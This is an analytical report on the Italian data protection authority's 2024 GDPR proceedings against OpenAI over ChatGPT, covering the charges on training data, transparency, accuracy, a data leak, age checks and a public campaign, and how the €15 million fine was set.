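# Italy's January 2024 notice to OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT breached EU data protection law

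## The 2023 investigation and what the notice was

On 26 January 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), served a formal notice on OpenAI, the American company that runs ChatGPT, alleging that the chatbot had breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on the use of personal data. The notice opened proceedings that ended in a €15 million fine, which the Garante announced in December 2024. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. In the judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), Judge Damiana Colla held that the Garante should have handed the case to its Irish counterpart, and did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

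The GDPR has applied since 2018 to almost anything an organisation does with information about identifiable people, including training a computer model on it. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and it is responsible for that use. Every use needs a legal basis, and Article 6 lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows a controller to use data without consent, unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh that interest. The controller must also be able to prove that it complies, a duty known as accountability.

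The law also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. Each member state has its own enforcement authority, and a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it is established. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the Italian case began, so the Garante could act alone for Italy.

### From a data leak to a restriction

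On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. After the press reported it, OpenAI confirmed that other users might also have seen paying subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their cards. The Garante opened an investigation on its own initiative.

The investigation soon went well beyond the leak. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority's final decision in the case (no. 755, hereafter Decision 755), gives the fullest account. The authority was at first concerned that OpenAI had not properly told people what it did with their data, that it seemed to have no legal basis for training its models on them, that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that the service had no age checks although it was meant for those over 13.

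On 30 March 2023 the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, used an urgency procedure to impose a provisional restriction on OpenAI's use of the personal data of people in Italy. The full panel of commissioners ratified the order on 8 April. ChatGPT could hardly serve Italians without handling their data, so OpenAI took it offline there. Press reports generally called the episode a ban, although the order legally restricted only the use of data.

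OpenAI wrote on 3 April to offer a meeting, and its managers spoke with the commissioners by video link on 5 April. In letters of 6 and 7 April, the company promised to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the restriction.

### The April 2023 order

The Garante responded on 11 April with order no. 114, which set nine conditions (Garante privacy, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). A press release the next day grouped them into five kinds (Garante privacy, *ChatGPT*, 2023). Several of the conditions concern non-users, people who never used ChatGPT but whose data were in the text OpenAI trained it on.

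| Kind | What OpenAI had to do | Deadline (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Publish a notice telling users and non-users how it processes their data for training and what rights they have; place a link to it where people can read it before they register | 30 April |
| Legal basis | Stop citing contract as the basis for training on users' data, and choose either consent or legitimate interest | 30 April |
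| Rights | Give non-users a tool to object to the use of their data for training, and users the same if it chose legitimate interest; give both a way to correct false data about themselves, or to have the data deleted if correction proved technically impossible | 30 April |
| Children | Ask every user in Italy for their age and turn away minors; then submit a plan for proper age verification, and start carrying it out | 30 April for the age question, 31 May for the plan, 30 September for the start |
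| Public campaign | Run a non-promotional campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May |

To restore the service, OpenAI had to meet only the seven conditions due on 30 April. The Garante also stated in the order that its investigation would continue and that it could still pursue any breaches it found. Meeting the conditions would therefore bring ChatGPT back but would not resolve any earlier breaches, so OpenAI could still face charges nine months later despite having done most of what the Garante asked.

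On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the seven conditions. It had chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis for training, published an explanation of how it trained its models, and put up forms for objecting and opting out. But it said it was still researching how to correct false data, and invited people to send in requests in the meantime. Its age check was also looser than the wording of the order, which referred to excluding minors. OpenAI blocked anyone who gave an age under 13, but let in teenagers of 13 to 17 if they confirmed that a parent had agreed. The Garante nevertheless allowed the service to resume, according to *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, a short item from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

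The other two conditions took longer. The Garante objected to the public campaign within days of its launch, and the dispute later became one of the charges. OpenAI sent the Garante a list of possible age verification methods on 31 May. The Garante replied on 22 June that choosing among them was the company's job. In September OpenAI chose an outside firm, Yoti, which would estimate a user's age from a selfie or check an identity document and pass only the result to OpenAI.

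### Two rounds of questions

Meanwhile, the Garante collected evidence through two formal requests for information. The first, of 4 April 2023, covered how ChatGPT worked, what OpenAI told people about their data, how it kept out children under 13, and the leak. OpenAI answered on 19 May. In the second, of 6 October, the Garante requested more information on age verification and followed up on the first answers. OpenAI replied on 20 November and attached six documents.

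OpenAI named three sources of training data: publicly available text on the internet, material licensed from third parties, and material from users or trainers it hired. In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Over 99% of the data for this stage came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a freely available archive of web pages. The rest was licensed datasets and data that OpenAI generated itself.

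OpenAI said it filtered out hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that mainly aggregate content, and skipped websites with large amounts of personal data. It said it could not exclude all personal information from training, because the models needed it to learn how language works and to understand what users ask. If ChatGPT produced something false about a person, it said, it would try to correct the model through further training and, if that failed, block the person's information from the answers. It denied using personal data for profiling or advertising.

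These are OpenAI's own statements. The Garante repeated them in Decision 755 and described no independent check of the training data. The 99% figure still strongly influenced the case. If nearly all the pre-training text came from the open web, the people mentioned in it may never have dealt with OpenAI or heard of it. The Garante counted 1.8 million monthly ChatGPT users in Italy in March 2023, but it considered the whole Italian population potentially affected by the training.

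### The notice as a legal step

Article 166(5) of Italy's Privacy Code, the statute that fits the GDPR into Italian law, governs the notice. The Garante's staff, known as its Office, issue such a notice when they consider that an investigation has found one or more breaches, and they must tell the controller which breaches they allege. The controller then has 30 days to send a written defence and may ask for a hearing. The notice is an accusation by the Office, and the Garante's four commissioners make the decision. They can drop a charge, or they can order the company to change its practices, fine it, or do both.

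OpenAI mainly risked a fine, since the April 2023 order had already dealt with the changes the Garante wanted. For the more serious breaches, the GDPR caps fines at €20 million or, for a company, 4% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher.

The Office alleged breaches of these provisions:

- Article 5, the basic principles, among them transparency, accuracy and accountability
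- Article 6, the need for a legal basis
- Article 8, parental consent for young children where an online service relies on consent
- Articles 12 and 13, the duty to give people clear information about the use of their data
- Articles 24 and 25(1), the duty to take suitable measures to comply and to build them into a service from the design stage
- Article 33, the duty to report a data leak to the authority, where possible within 72 hours
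- Article 83(5)(d), part of the article on fines, which the Office cited for the public campaign

The last reference, to letter (d), looks like a slip for letter (e). Letter (d) concerns duties under certain national laws, while letter (e) covers disobeying an authority's order. The Garante used letter (e) in Decision 755.

The charges related to ChatGPT as it stood on 30 March 2023, the day of the restriction. The Garante therefore examined the 14 March 2023 privacy policy and the registration process of the time, which had no age check. OpenAI's improvements from April onwards could reduce a fine but were no defence to the charges. The only exception was the charge about the campaign, which had a deadline of 15 May.

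### The announcement and how the press read it

The Garante made the notice public on 29 January 2024, three days after serving it. The announcement, Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2024), is a few sentences long, in Italian and English. It names no specific breach and no article of the GDPR. It says OpenAI has 30 days to reply and that the Garante will take account of the work of the ChatGPT taskforce. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, set up the taskforce in April 2023.

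The English version is worded more strongly than the Italian. In the Italian, the evidence "may" amount to one or more unlawful acts (*possano configurare uno o più illeciti*), whereas in the English it "pointed to the existence of breaches", under the headline that the Garante "notifies breaches of privacy law to OpenAI". The difference is not consistent throughout, because the Italian also opens by describing the notice as one for having broken the rules, and the English later refers to "alleged breaches". Still, someone who read only the English could easily mistake the accusation for a finding.

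In *ChatGPT accused of violating EU data privacy rules by Italian regulators*, a report for the Associated Press, Chan (2024) first wrote that the regulators had told OpenAI that ChatGPT "has violated" EU rules. With no charges to describe, Chan listed the reasons for the 2023 restriction: the leak, the missing age check, the doubtful legal basis for training and the false statements about people. All four turned out to be among the charges, but Chan's list did not include two others, the shortcomings of the privacy policy and the dispute over the public campaign.

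OpenAI responded that "our practices align with GDPR and other privacy laws" and that it worked to reduce the personal data in its training. This response described its practices in January 2024 and did not address the accusation, which was about March 2023.

### The defence and the hearing

The thirty days from 26 January ended on 25 February 2024. OpenAI filed its defence on 11 March, 45 days after the notice. It probably received an extension, but neither Decision 755 nor the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma records one. The Garante did not treat the defence as late and addressed its arguments charge by charge.

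On 15 February, twenty days after the notice, the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's establishment in the EU. This recognition would later decide the case in court.

The hearing took place at the Garante's offices in Rome on 11 April 2024. (One passage of Decision 755 dates the minutes to 19 April, but the judgment also gives the 11th.) OpenAI stressed how far it had cooperated since the first order. It said that in early 2023 it had fewer than 400 employees and was receiving questions from many data protection authorities at once. It also said that it had not foreseen ChatGPT's popularity or aimed the service at Italy, since the interface was then only in English. It added that it had received no complaints or requests from people seeking to exercise their rights between November 2022 and March 2023, and inferred that users had suffered no harm.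 That argument is weak for non-users, because OpenAI conceded at the same hearing that it had at first given them no way to opt out. On 23 April it sent the Garante its turnover figures and some further answers.

The public first learned the charges on 20 December 2024, nearly eleven months after the notice, when the Garante announced Decision 755. The decision sets out each charge with OpenAI's reply, but the Garante blacked out some passages, including several points of OpenAI's defence on the data leak. Since a court annulled the decision, the official web page for Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) has shown only a message saying that the authority has temporarily removed the text because of the judgment. Copies remain on other legal websites.

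## The charges about training data and accuracy, and the European taskforce's views

In three of its charges, the Garante's Office alleged that OpenAI could not show a legal basis for training its models on personal data, that it had not properly told people about the training, and that ChatGPT generated false information about people. In Decision 755 the Garante upheld the first two charges. It sent the accuracy charge to Ireland undecided, along with the larger question of whether legitimate interest can justify this kind of training at all.

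### Proof of a legal basis

The charge combined the need for a legal basis (Article 6) with accountability (Article 5(2)), and concerned whether OpenAI had chosen a basis before processing began. The EDPB had stated in 2019 guidelines that a controller must identify its basis before it starts using the data. The Office concluded that OpenAI had to show it had done so, and found no evidence of this in the file.

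The evidence consisted mostly of dates. ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022. On 11 January 2023, OpenAI and its outside lawyers began work on a legitimate-interest assessment, which weighs the company's interest against people's rights. It was to form part of a data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of data. The first draft of the impact assessment is dated 24 February 2023. OpenAI handed over a separate, undated legitimate-interest assessment only in November 2023, after the Garante had asked for more information. After the hearing, OpenAI wrote that it had completed the first draft of that document on 24 February 2023 too, so by its own account it had completed no draft of either assessment until twelve weeks after the launch.

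OpenAI also said the February draft covered training on users' conversations. In the Garante's summary of its defence, OpenAI does not say whether the draft also covered the web pages that made up nearly all the pre-training text.

OpenAI also pointed to its privacy policies. In the 14 March 2023 version, it said it relied on legitimate interests when developing its services. The Garante considered this too late and too unclear. OpenAI had not cited the relevant provision or named the interests it was pursuing, and people need to know these to exercise their right to object. At the hearing, OpenAI said that the policy in force at launch already gave legitimate interest as the basis for improving the service. That policy would be the only evidence from the launch date, but the Garante discussed only the March version in its reasoning on this charge. Even if OpenAI was right, a statement to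 users about improving the service would prove little about data taken from non-users.

The Garante found breaches of both articles and treated them as a completed infringement, dated to launch day. This charge and those on information and age checks accounted for €9 million of the fine.

The Garante expressly left open whether legitimate interest was a suitable legal basis for training, and sent that question to Ireland. The finding on Article 6 is the weaker part of the charge because the Garante found a breach without deciding whether any of the six legal bases applied. The finding on accountability is easier to defend, since a draft from February and an undated document cannot prove that OpenAI had chosen a legal basis by November. OpenAI challenged both findings in court, but the Tribunale di Roma did not rule on them.

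### When the GDPR began to apply

OpenAI's main answer was that it had needed no legal basis on 30 November 2022 because the GDPR did not yet apply to it. It had released ChatGPT as a free "research preview", an interface for trying out its research. It argued that the law, and with it the duty to document a legal basis, applied only once people in the EU "discovered" ChatGPT and began to use it as a service. OpenAI had collected the web data and trained GPT-3, an earlier model, before the launch, when in its view EU law did not apply to it.

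Article 3(2)(a) of the GDPR applies the regulation to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not they charge for them. Under the EDPB's guidelines on territorial scope, the company must intend to make such an offer. The EU's Court of Justice listed some signs of this intention in *Pammer* and *Hotel Alpenhof*, two joined cases about traders who direct their business at another country. The signs include mentions of the EU, the international nature of the business and advertising aimed at a member state.

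The Garante replied that offering a service is something the company does, so whether the law applies cannot depend on when the public discovers the service. Because ChatGPT was online, free and easy to use, the Garante inferred that OpenAI intended to serve the whole world. It also noted that OpenAI's lawyers had started on the GDPR paperwork within six weeks.

The Garante had good reason to reject "discovery" as the test. OpenAI never gave a date for the discovery, and under its theory a company could not know when its duties began. The evidence that OpenAI intended in November to offer the service in the EU is weaker. Under Recital 23 of the GDPR, a website's mere accessibility in the EU does not prove an intention to offer services there. Many websites are free and easy to use, so those features are weak evidence too. The lawyers' work shows what OpenAI understood in January but does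 not show what it intended at launch.

The evidence that the GDPR applied is stronger for later months. OpenAI introduced a paid subscription on 1 February 2023 and had subscribers in Italy by March, so the GDPR very probably applied before the Garante's restriction of 30 March. But the Garante dated the breach to 30 November 2022, so its case depended on the GDPR applying by then. OpenAI made this a separate ground of appeal, and the judge set the question aside.

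In the notice, the Office suggested that OpenAI should have chosen a legal basis when it first gathered data through web scraping, the automated collection of text from websites. In Decision 755, the Garante instead used ChatGPT's launch as the relevant date, so it did not rule on whether EU law covered the earlier scraping.

### What OpenAI told people

Articles 12 and 13 require a controller to tell people, in clear and plain language, why it uses their data and on what legal basis. Article 5(1)(a) adds a general principle of transparency. The Garante found that OpenAI's privacy policy of 14 March 2023 was available only in English, even for minors, and that the registration pages linked to the policy too late for people to read it before entering their data.

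The policy's content was also deficient. OpenAI listed purposes such as to "provide, administer, maintain, improve and/or analyze the Services" and to "conduct research", without matching them to particular kinds of data. It described anonymous and "de-identified" information as if they were the same, although de-identified data can sometimes be traced back to a person. It did not explain that it trained models on users' conversations. Non-users received no information, because OpenAI had written the policy only for users.

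OpenAI replied that users had known about the training from the start. Before their first conversation, users saw a pop-up notice that AI trainers might review their messages to improve OpenAI's systems, with a warning not to share sensitive information. They could opt out by contacting support or, from February 2023, through an online form. As for non-users, OpenAI said it had published more than 170 posts, research papers and other items since 2016. These included documents on GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020 that described training on public web data.

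The Garante was not persuaded. It reasoned that people used to online services would not guess that "improving" one meant training a generative AI model, and that pop-ups or help articles could add to a privacy policy but not replace it. It also saw no reason for ordinary people to look for OpenAI's research papers. OpenAI had argued that it was a specialist research organisation surprised by its sudden popularity. The Garante replied that, if so, the public was even less likely to have read its publications.

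The pop-up counts in OpenAI's favour as far as users are concerned, though it did not give a legal basis. Non-users had nothing comparable. OpenAI did not add a link to an explanation of its training at the top of the privacy policy until April 2023, after the restriction. The Garante upheld the charge in full. It considered the lack of information serious enough to breach the general principle of transparency as well as the specific duties.

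The part about non-users, however, has a legal gap. Article 13 applies when a company collects data directly from the person. Article 14 covers data from other sources, such as websites, but the Office did not allege a breach of it and the Garante did not find one. Article 14(5) excuses a company from informing each person where that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and OpenAI cited this exemption in its appeal. The exemption would probably not have helped much, because a company that relies on it must still make the information public. The general principle in Article 5(1)(a) also protects non-users, whichever article applies.

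### False statements about people

Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data promptly. With an ordinary database, someone can find the wrong entry and change it. OpenAI explained at the hearing that its model is not a database. It consists of numbers and produces text by predicting which word is likely to come next. An answer about a named person can therefore be fluent but false, with no single entry to correct. The Garante nevertheless treated generated statements about people as personal data subject to the accuracy rule.

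The Office offered little evidence for the accuracy charge. It relied on the observation in the March 2023 restriction that ChatGPT's answers did not always match the facts. Decision 755 gives no example of a false statement about an Italian and no estimate of how often such errors occurred. But OpenAI did not deny the problem, and said no language model could be fully accurate.

OpenAI argued that it warned people about errors and worked to reduce them. Since the launch, it had shown users a pop-up warning that answers might be wrong, and it said nobody should treat ChatGPT as an accurate source of information. It had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, except public figures. When people emailed to report a false statement about themselves, it offered the remedies it had described during the investigation, which were further training and,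 if that failed, blocking. OpenAI also cited a November 2023 study in which its models had the lowest rate of "hallucinations", or invented content, among the main services.

That study is weak evidence on this charge. It appeared months after 30 March 2023, the date the charge concerned, and a better average than competitors' does not help someone about whom ChatGPT keeps repeating a falsehood. Blocking is more useful to that person, but it can remove true information and leaves the model unchanged. The Garante did not say whether blocking counts as correction or erasure under the GDPR.

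The Italian authority said the accuracy problem was far from resolved and noted that OpenAI was still developing its remedies. It therefore classed the alleged breach as continuing and sent the file to the Irish authority. OpenAI had said it would discuss accuracy with the Irish authority.

### The ChatGPT taskforce

The EDPB created the ChatGPT taskforce two days after the April 2023 order. At the time, each national authority was free to investigate OpenAI separately, and the taskforce was meant to help them cooperate. The Garante had promised to take the taskforce's work into account. The taskforce's report followed on 23 May 2024, after OpenAI's hearing but before Decision 755.

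The report had limited legal weight. EDPB (2024) described its views as preliminary and said they did not prejudge any authority's investigation. According to Reuters, the taskforce presented them as a "common denominator" among the national authorities, whose investigations were still under way.

On web scraping, the taskforce neither accepted nor rejected OpenAI's reliance on legitimate interest. *The Data Brief*, a bulletin from the London barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, explains that the taskforce thought adequate safeguards could reduce the impact on people and so help the balance come out in the company's favour. *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a summary by the Irish law firm William Fry, lists the taskforce's examples of safeguards, which were technical measures, precise collection criteria, and excluding certain categories of data and certain sources. OpenAI would have to prove that its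 safeguards worked. The taskforce also wanted companies to delete or anonymise scraped personal data, according to *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, an article from the compliance news service GRIP.

The GDPR protects sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, more strictly than other personal data. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The law firm Philip Lee noted that, in the taskforce's view, being publicly available online is not enough to meet this test. The taskforce accepted that a company can hardly check every item in a vast dataset, which makes filtering more important.

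On fairness, the taskforce wrote that OpenAI should not use its terms of service to shift responsibility for compliance onto users, according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). On transparency, it wanted OpenAI to tell users clearly that it might train on what they typed, which DailyAI also reported. This supports the Garante's objection to the vague wording of the March 2023 policy.

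The taskforce was firmest on accuracy. It acknowledged that a system based on probabilities "may also produce biased or made up outputs" (quoted by Reuters), but expected that users would take the answers as fact. It therefore considered OpenAI's warnings useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (quoted by Silicon Republic). This undercuts a large part of OpenAI's defence. According to GRIP, the taskforce also observed that OpenAI steered people towards erasure when it could not correct a false statement.

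The Garante only partly kept its promise. It used the report in its reasoning on accuracy, the only one of the three charges it did not decide, but did not cite it on legal basis or transparency. The taskforce had warned of "biased or made up" text, but the Garante paraphrased this in Italian as distorted or discriminatory text, leaving out the invented facts that the accuracy charge was about.

### Later guidance on legitimate interest

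The EDPB adopted an opinion on AI models on 17 December 2024 that returned to the question of legitimate interest. The Garante had adopted Decision 755 six weeks earlier, so the opinion played no part in its reasoning, though the Garante did not announce the decision until 20 December. EDPB (2024) set out what authorities should consider when a company relies on legitimate interest to develop or deploy a model. Fortune (2024) reported that the opinion confirmed legitimate interest as a potentially valid basis for training, and that Meta welcomed this but complained about the delay.

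The EDPB accepted that developing a conversational assistant could be a legitimate interest, but the opinion did not clear any particular company. A company must also show that it needs the personal data and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. The EDPB warned that scraping without sufficient safeguards could significantly affect people, because it indiscriminately collects large amounts of data about many of them.

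The EDPB gave more detailed advice in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted in July 2026 and open for public comment until 30 October. It considers consent an unlikely basis for scraping because companies usually have no contact with the people concerned, which supports OpenAI's argument that asking for consent would have been impractical. The draft also gives an example of a text model that would generally pass the balancing test. Its developer uses only freely accessible sources where people have clearly made the content public themselves, takes steps to stop the model from memorising and repeating data, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources in a public privacy policy. In March 2023, OpenAI would have struggled to match this example because its privacy policy did not cover the scraped data and non-users had no way to opt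 out.

The draft is also relevant to the information charge. In it, the EDPB accepts that a company may not have to contact everyone whose data it scrapes, but says the company must always publish the required information, including its legal basis and as full a list of sources as possible. OpenAI's research papers would be a poor substitute for that disclosure.

The EDPB wrote that developers should consider the final result of training, and that a model expected to produce personal data should comply with the accuracy principle. This makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT was never meant to be a reliable source. But the EDPB also stated that accuracy depends on why a company uses the data, which leaves room for dispute about how accurate a general-purpose chatbot has to be.

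## The charges about the data leak, children and the public campaign, and the €15 million fine

The facts behind the other three charges were mostly undisputed. OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 leak to the Garante, had not asked new users their age, and had run a public information campaign without the Garante's agreement. The Garante upheld all three charges, dropping only the allegation about children's consent.

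### The data leak

Article 33 gives the controller 72 hours to report a leak after learning of it. The controller need not report a leak that is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected as well.

OpenAI explained the leak four days later in a post titled *March 20 ChatGPT outage*. Its servers kept copies of user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, and reached it through a shared pool of connections managed by the open-source library redis-py. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it, even if that request was for a different user. This usually caused an error message, but if the leftover data was of the expected type, ChatGPT displayed it as if it belonged to the second user. At 1 a.m. Pacific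 time on 20 March, OpenAI changed its server in a way that caused a surge of cancelled requests, and the bug began to leak data.

Besides conversation titles, some users may have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. For nine hours, subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who opened the page for managing their subscription might have seen another subscriber's contact and card details, though never a full card number. Some confirmation emails also went to the wrong people. The bug may have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers active in those hours, including 440 people in Italy, but OpenAI believed that very few of them had their details shown to someone else.

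A user reported the problem at 7:50 a.m., and OpenAI fixed it the same day. On 23 March, within the 72-hour deadline, OpenAI reported the leak to Ireland's Data Protection Commission and included the number of people affected in each EU country. It emailed those people the next day. It sent nothing to the Garante, which learned of the leak from the press.

OpenAI said it was about to open an Irish subsidiary as its only EU establishment, and had assumed in good faith that the Irish authority would pass the information on to the others. It was relying on the one-stop-shop, the GDPR rule that a company established in the EU deals with a single lead authority on cross-border matters. The Garante replied that OpenAI could not use the one-stop-shop in March 2023 because it had no EU establishment. OpenAI incorporated the Irish company only on 24 March, the day after its report. Registering a company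 would not have been enough anyway, because the EDPB had said in a 2019 opinion that an establishment must be a real and lasting operation. OpenAI therefore had to notify the authority of every country with affected users. The Garante treated the failure to do so as an infringement completed on 23 March 2023, when the 72 hours ran out.

The Garante's position is strong on the law as it stood that week. OpenAI could hardly argue that the leak was too trivial to report, because it had reported the leak to Ireland. The Garante's Office had also argued that OpenAI admitted a high risk by emailing the people affected. OpenAI answered that it had warned them voluntarily, and the Garante did not repeat the argument in Decision 755. The Garante was right to leave it out, since treating a voluntary warning as an admission would discourage companies from warning people.

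### Age checks

OpenAI's terms of March 2023 required users to be at least 13, and those under 18 to have a parent's permission. But OpenAI didn't ask users for their age when they registered, or for confirmation that a parent had agreed. Its privacy policy only gave an email address for reporting that a child under 13 had provided personal data.

The Office alleged breaches of Articles 8, 24 and 25(1). Article 8 applies when an online service relies on consent to use a child's data. Below a certain age, a parent must give or authorise that consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that the parent has done so. Articles 24 and 25(1) set a general duty to take suitable measures, whatever the legal basis for using the data. The Office argued that without any age check, ChatGPT could give children answers unsuited to their development.

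OpenAI replied that it did not aim ChatGPT at minors and that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required age verification. It said it had voluntarily introduced age checks after the April 2023 order, going beyond normal market practice. It also said it protected users of all ages by removing some adult and illegal material from its training text, training its models to refuse harmful requests, and filtering users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers. It argued that Article 8 did not apply because it relied on contract to provide the service and on legitimate interest to train its models, and never on consent.

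The Garante accepted the argument about Article 8 and dropped that part of the charge, but found that OpenAI had not met the requirements for relying on a contract. Under EDPB guidelines from 2019, a company that relies on a contract must be able to show that the contract is valid under national law. OpenAI had explained that it required a parent's permission partly to support the validity of its contract with a teenager. With no age check, it could not know which users needed permission or whether they had it, so it could not show that those contracts were valid. The Garante concluded that OpenAI had not taken suitable measures, and upheld the charge under Articles 24 and 25(1) as a completed infringement dated to ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022.

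This reasoning largely answers the objection that no law required age verification. Articles 24 and 25 do not list particular measures, so the lack of a rule about age checks does not settle whether OpenAI needed them. The Garante was less thorough about what OpenAI should have done, because it did not weigh the available technology or its cost, both of which Article 25 requires a controller to consider. Reliable checks are difficult. Yoti, which OpenAI later hired, estimated ages from selfies with an average error of 1.79 years, too much to separate 12-year-olds from 13-year-olds reliably. But in March 2023 OpenAI did not even ask for a date of birth, a cheap step that it added within weeks of the April order.

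In announcing the fine, Garante Privacy (2024) described the problem as a risk of unsuitable answers to children under 13, but its legal reasoning in Decision 755 was mostly about contracts with teenagers. It gave no example of a child receiving a harmful answer and no estimate of how many minors used ChatGPT.

The Garante has continued to act on age checks. In July 2026 it fined the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, €158,000 for several breaches and also found weaknesses in its age verification, according to *AI*, a report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor.

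### The public campaign

The last condition in the April 2023 order required OpenAI to agree a public information campaign with the Garante and run it by 15 May. The campaign was meant to reach people who had no other reason to visit OpenAI's website. OpenAI had to tell them that it had probably collected their data for training, that it had published an explanation online, and that they could ask it to delete their data.

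On 15 May OpenAI reported that it had complied with the order. The newspaper *La Repubblica* had published an interview with Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, in that day's business supplement. OpenAI had also bought a full page in each of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and put up a page for users on its website. It had begun work on an educational video, which it hoped to finish with the Garante and release through the Garante's channels. It had arranged nothing on radio or television, which the order also required.

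Three days later the Garante expressed "strong opposition" (*forte contrarietà*) because OpenAI had run the campaign without informing it or agreeing the terms with it. It asked for a new plan by the following day, and later extended the deadline to 23 May. OpenAI then offered to arrange messages on national television and radio. On 22 June the Garante replied that it had too little information to judge the proposed social media activity, that the plans for newspapers and television fell below its expectations, and that OpenAI could not use its logo. Decision 755 records no further exchange about the campaign before the notice seven months later.

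OpenAI said in its defence that it had acted quickly and in good faith, despite having just over a month, no marketing department and no experience of such campaigns. At the hearing it called the dispute a misunderstanding. It acknowledged that it had gone ahead without an agreed text, but said the order had already made the main points clear. It offered to run a new campaign with the Garante.

The Garante found that OpenAI had disobeyed its order, and dated the completed infringement to 15 May 2023. It reasoned that OpenAI had not agreed the campaign with it, and that the choice of media, the format and the very short duration made the campaign unlikely to reach the public, especially non-users. OpenAI's own account supports the finding that it had not agreed the content, and the campaign had plainly not run on radio or television by the deadline. The criticism of the duration is weaker,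 because the order had set no minimum length, budget or audience. OpenAI raised a related objection in its appeal, arguing that the Garante had breached the principle that punishable conduct must be clearly defined in law.

In Decision 755 the Garante also changed the notice's reference to Article 83(5)(d), apparently a slip, to letter (e), which covers disobeying an authority's order. It did not explain the change, which probably did OpenAI little harm. The Office had described the charge from the start as a failure to carry out the campaign, OpenAI had defended itself on that basis, and the maximum fine is the same under both letters. None of the ten grounds of appeal that the Tribunale di Roma listed mentions letter (d).

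### How the Garante reached €15 million

The Garante divided the fine into three parts. It based the legal limits on OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, which was about $1.03 billion (€948 million). The ceiling for the more serious breaches, 4% of turnover, was therefore about €37.9 million. Failure to report a leak is in a less serious category, with a ceiling of €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher.

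| Breaches | Seriousness according to the Garante | Fine | Legal ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis, transparency and age checks together | High | €9,000,000 | About €37.9 million |
| Failure to report the leak | Low | €320,000 | About €19 million |
| Public campaign | High | €5,680,000 | About €37.9 million |

The total equals 1.58% of turnover, or about 40% of the €37.9 million ceiling. The Garante treated the three parts as separate conduct, so each had its own ceiling and the total could legally have been much higher.

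The Garante merged the charges on legal basis, transparency and age checks under Article 83(3). When a company commits several breaches through the same or linked uses of data, this rule limits the total fine to the maximum for the most serious one. The Garante reasoned that the three breaches were connected closely enough in purpose, place and time to form a single course of conduct, and it considered the lack of transparency the most serious. The merger helped OpenAI by giving it one ceiling for three breaches. But the decision did not show how much of the €9 million related to each, so if a court had rejected only one of the findings, nobody could have worked out from the decision how much to subtract.

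The Garante rated the merged breaches as highly serious because they affected basic principles of the GDPR, involved a new and fast-spreading technology, and potentially concerned everyone in Italy with information online. The data had also probably included sensitive information and information about minors. The Garante gave OpenAI no credit for the short duration, from 30 November 2022 to 30 March 2023, because only its own intervention had ended the breaches. This four-month duration is hard to reconcile with the Garante's finding that all three breaches were completed on launch day.

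The regulator was lenient about the leak because it affected few Italians, the data were ordinary, and OpenAI had fixed the bug quickly and reported it, though to the wrong authority. It was much stricter about the public campaign, imposing a fine almost 18 times as large as the one for the leak. It stressed that ChatGPT's return to Italy had depended on the order, and did not accept OpenAI's small size or the short deadline as excuses. However, the regulator had let the service resume before the campaign was due.

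The Garante also counted two other factors against OpenAI. It held the company highly responsible for launching without adequate safeguards, and said the breaches had given it a competitive advantage and financial benefits. OpenAI had denied any economic gain, and the Garante did not quantify the benefit.

The Garante considered OpenAI's improvements after March 2023 in the company's favour. OpenAI had rewritten its privacy policy and made it easier to find, introduced an age check, and taken steps to limit the personal data in its training. The Garante said in its announcement that the fine reflected OpenAI's cooperative attitude. It is unclear how much these factors reduced the fine, because the Garante published the final amounts but no starting figure.

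The order to pay at the end of Decision 755 also lists the breached provisions incorrectly. It includes Article 32, on data security, although the reasoning concerns Article 33, and it omits Article 83(5)(e), the basis for more than a third of the fine.

### Negligence

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Deutsche Wohnen* on 5 December 2023 that an authority can fine a company under the GDPR only if the company broke the law intentionally or negligently. OpenAI relied on this judgment to argue that the Office had offered no evidence of fault in the notice. OpenAI also said that it was a research organisation that had not planned a major consumer service, and that it had improved its practices quickly once ChatGPT became popular.

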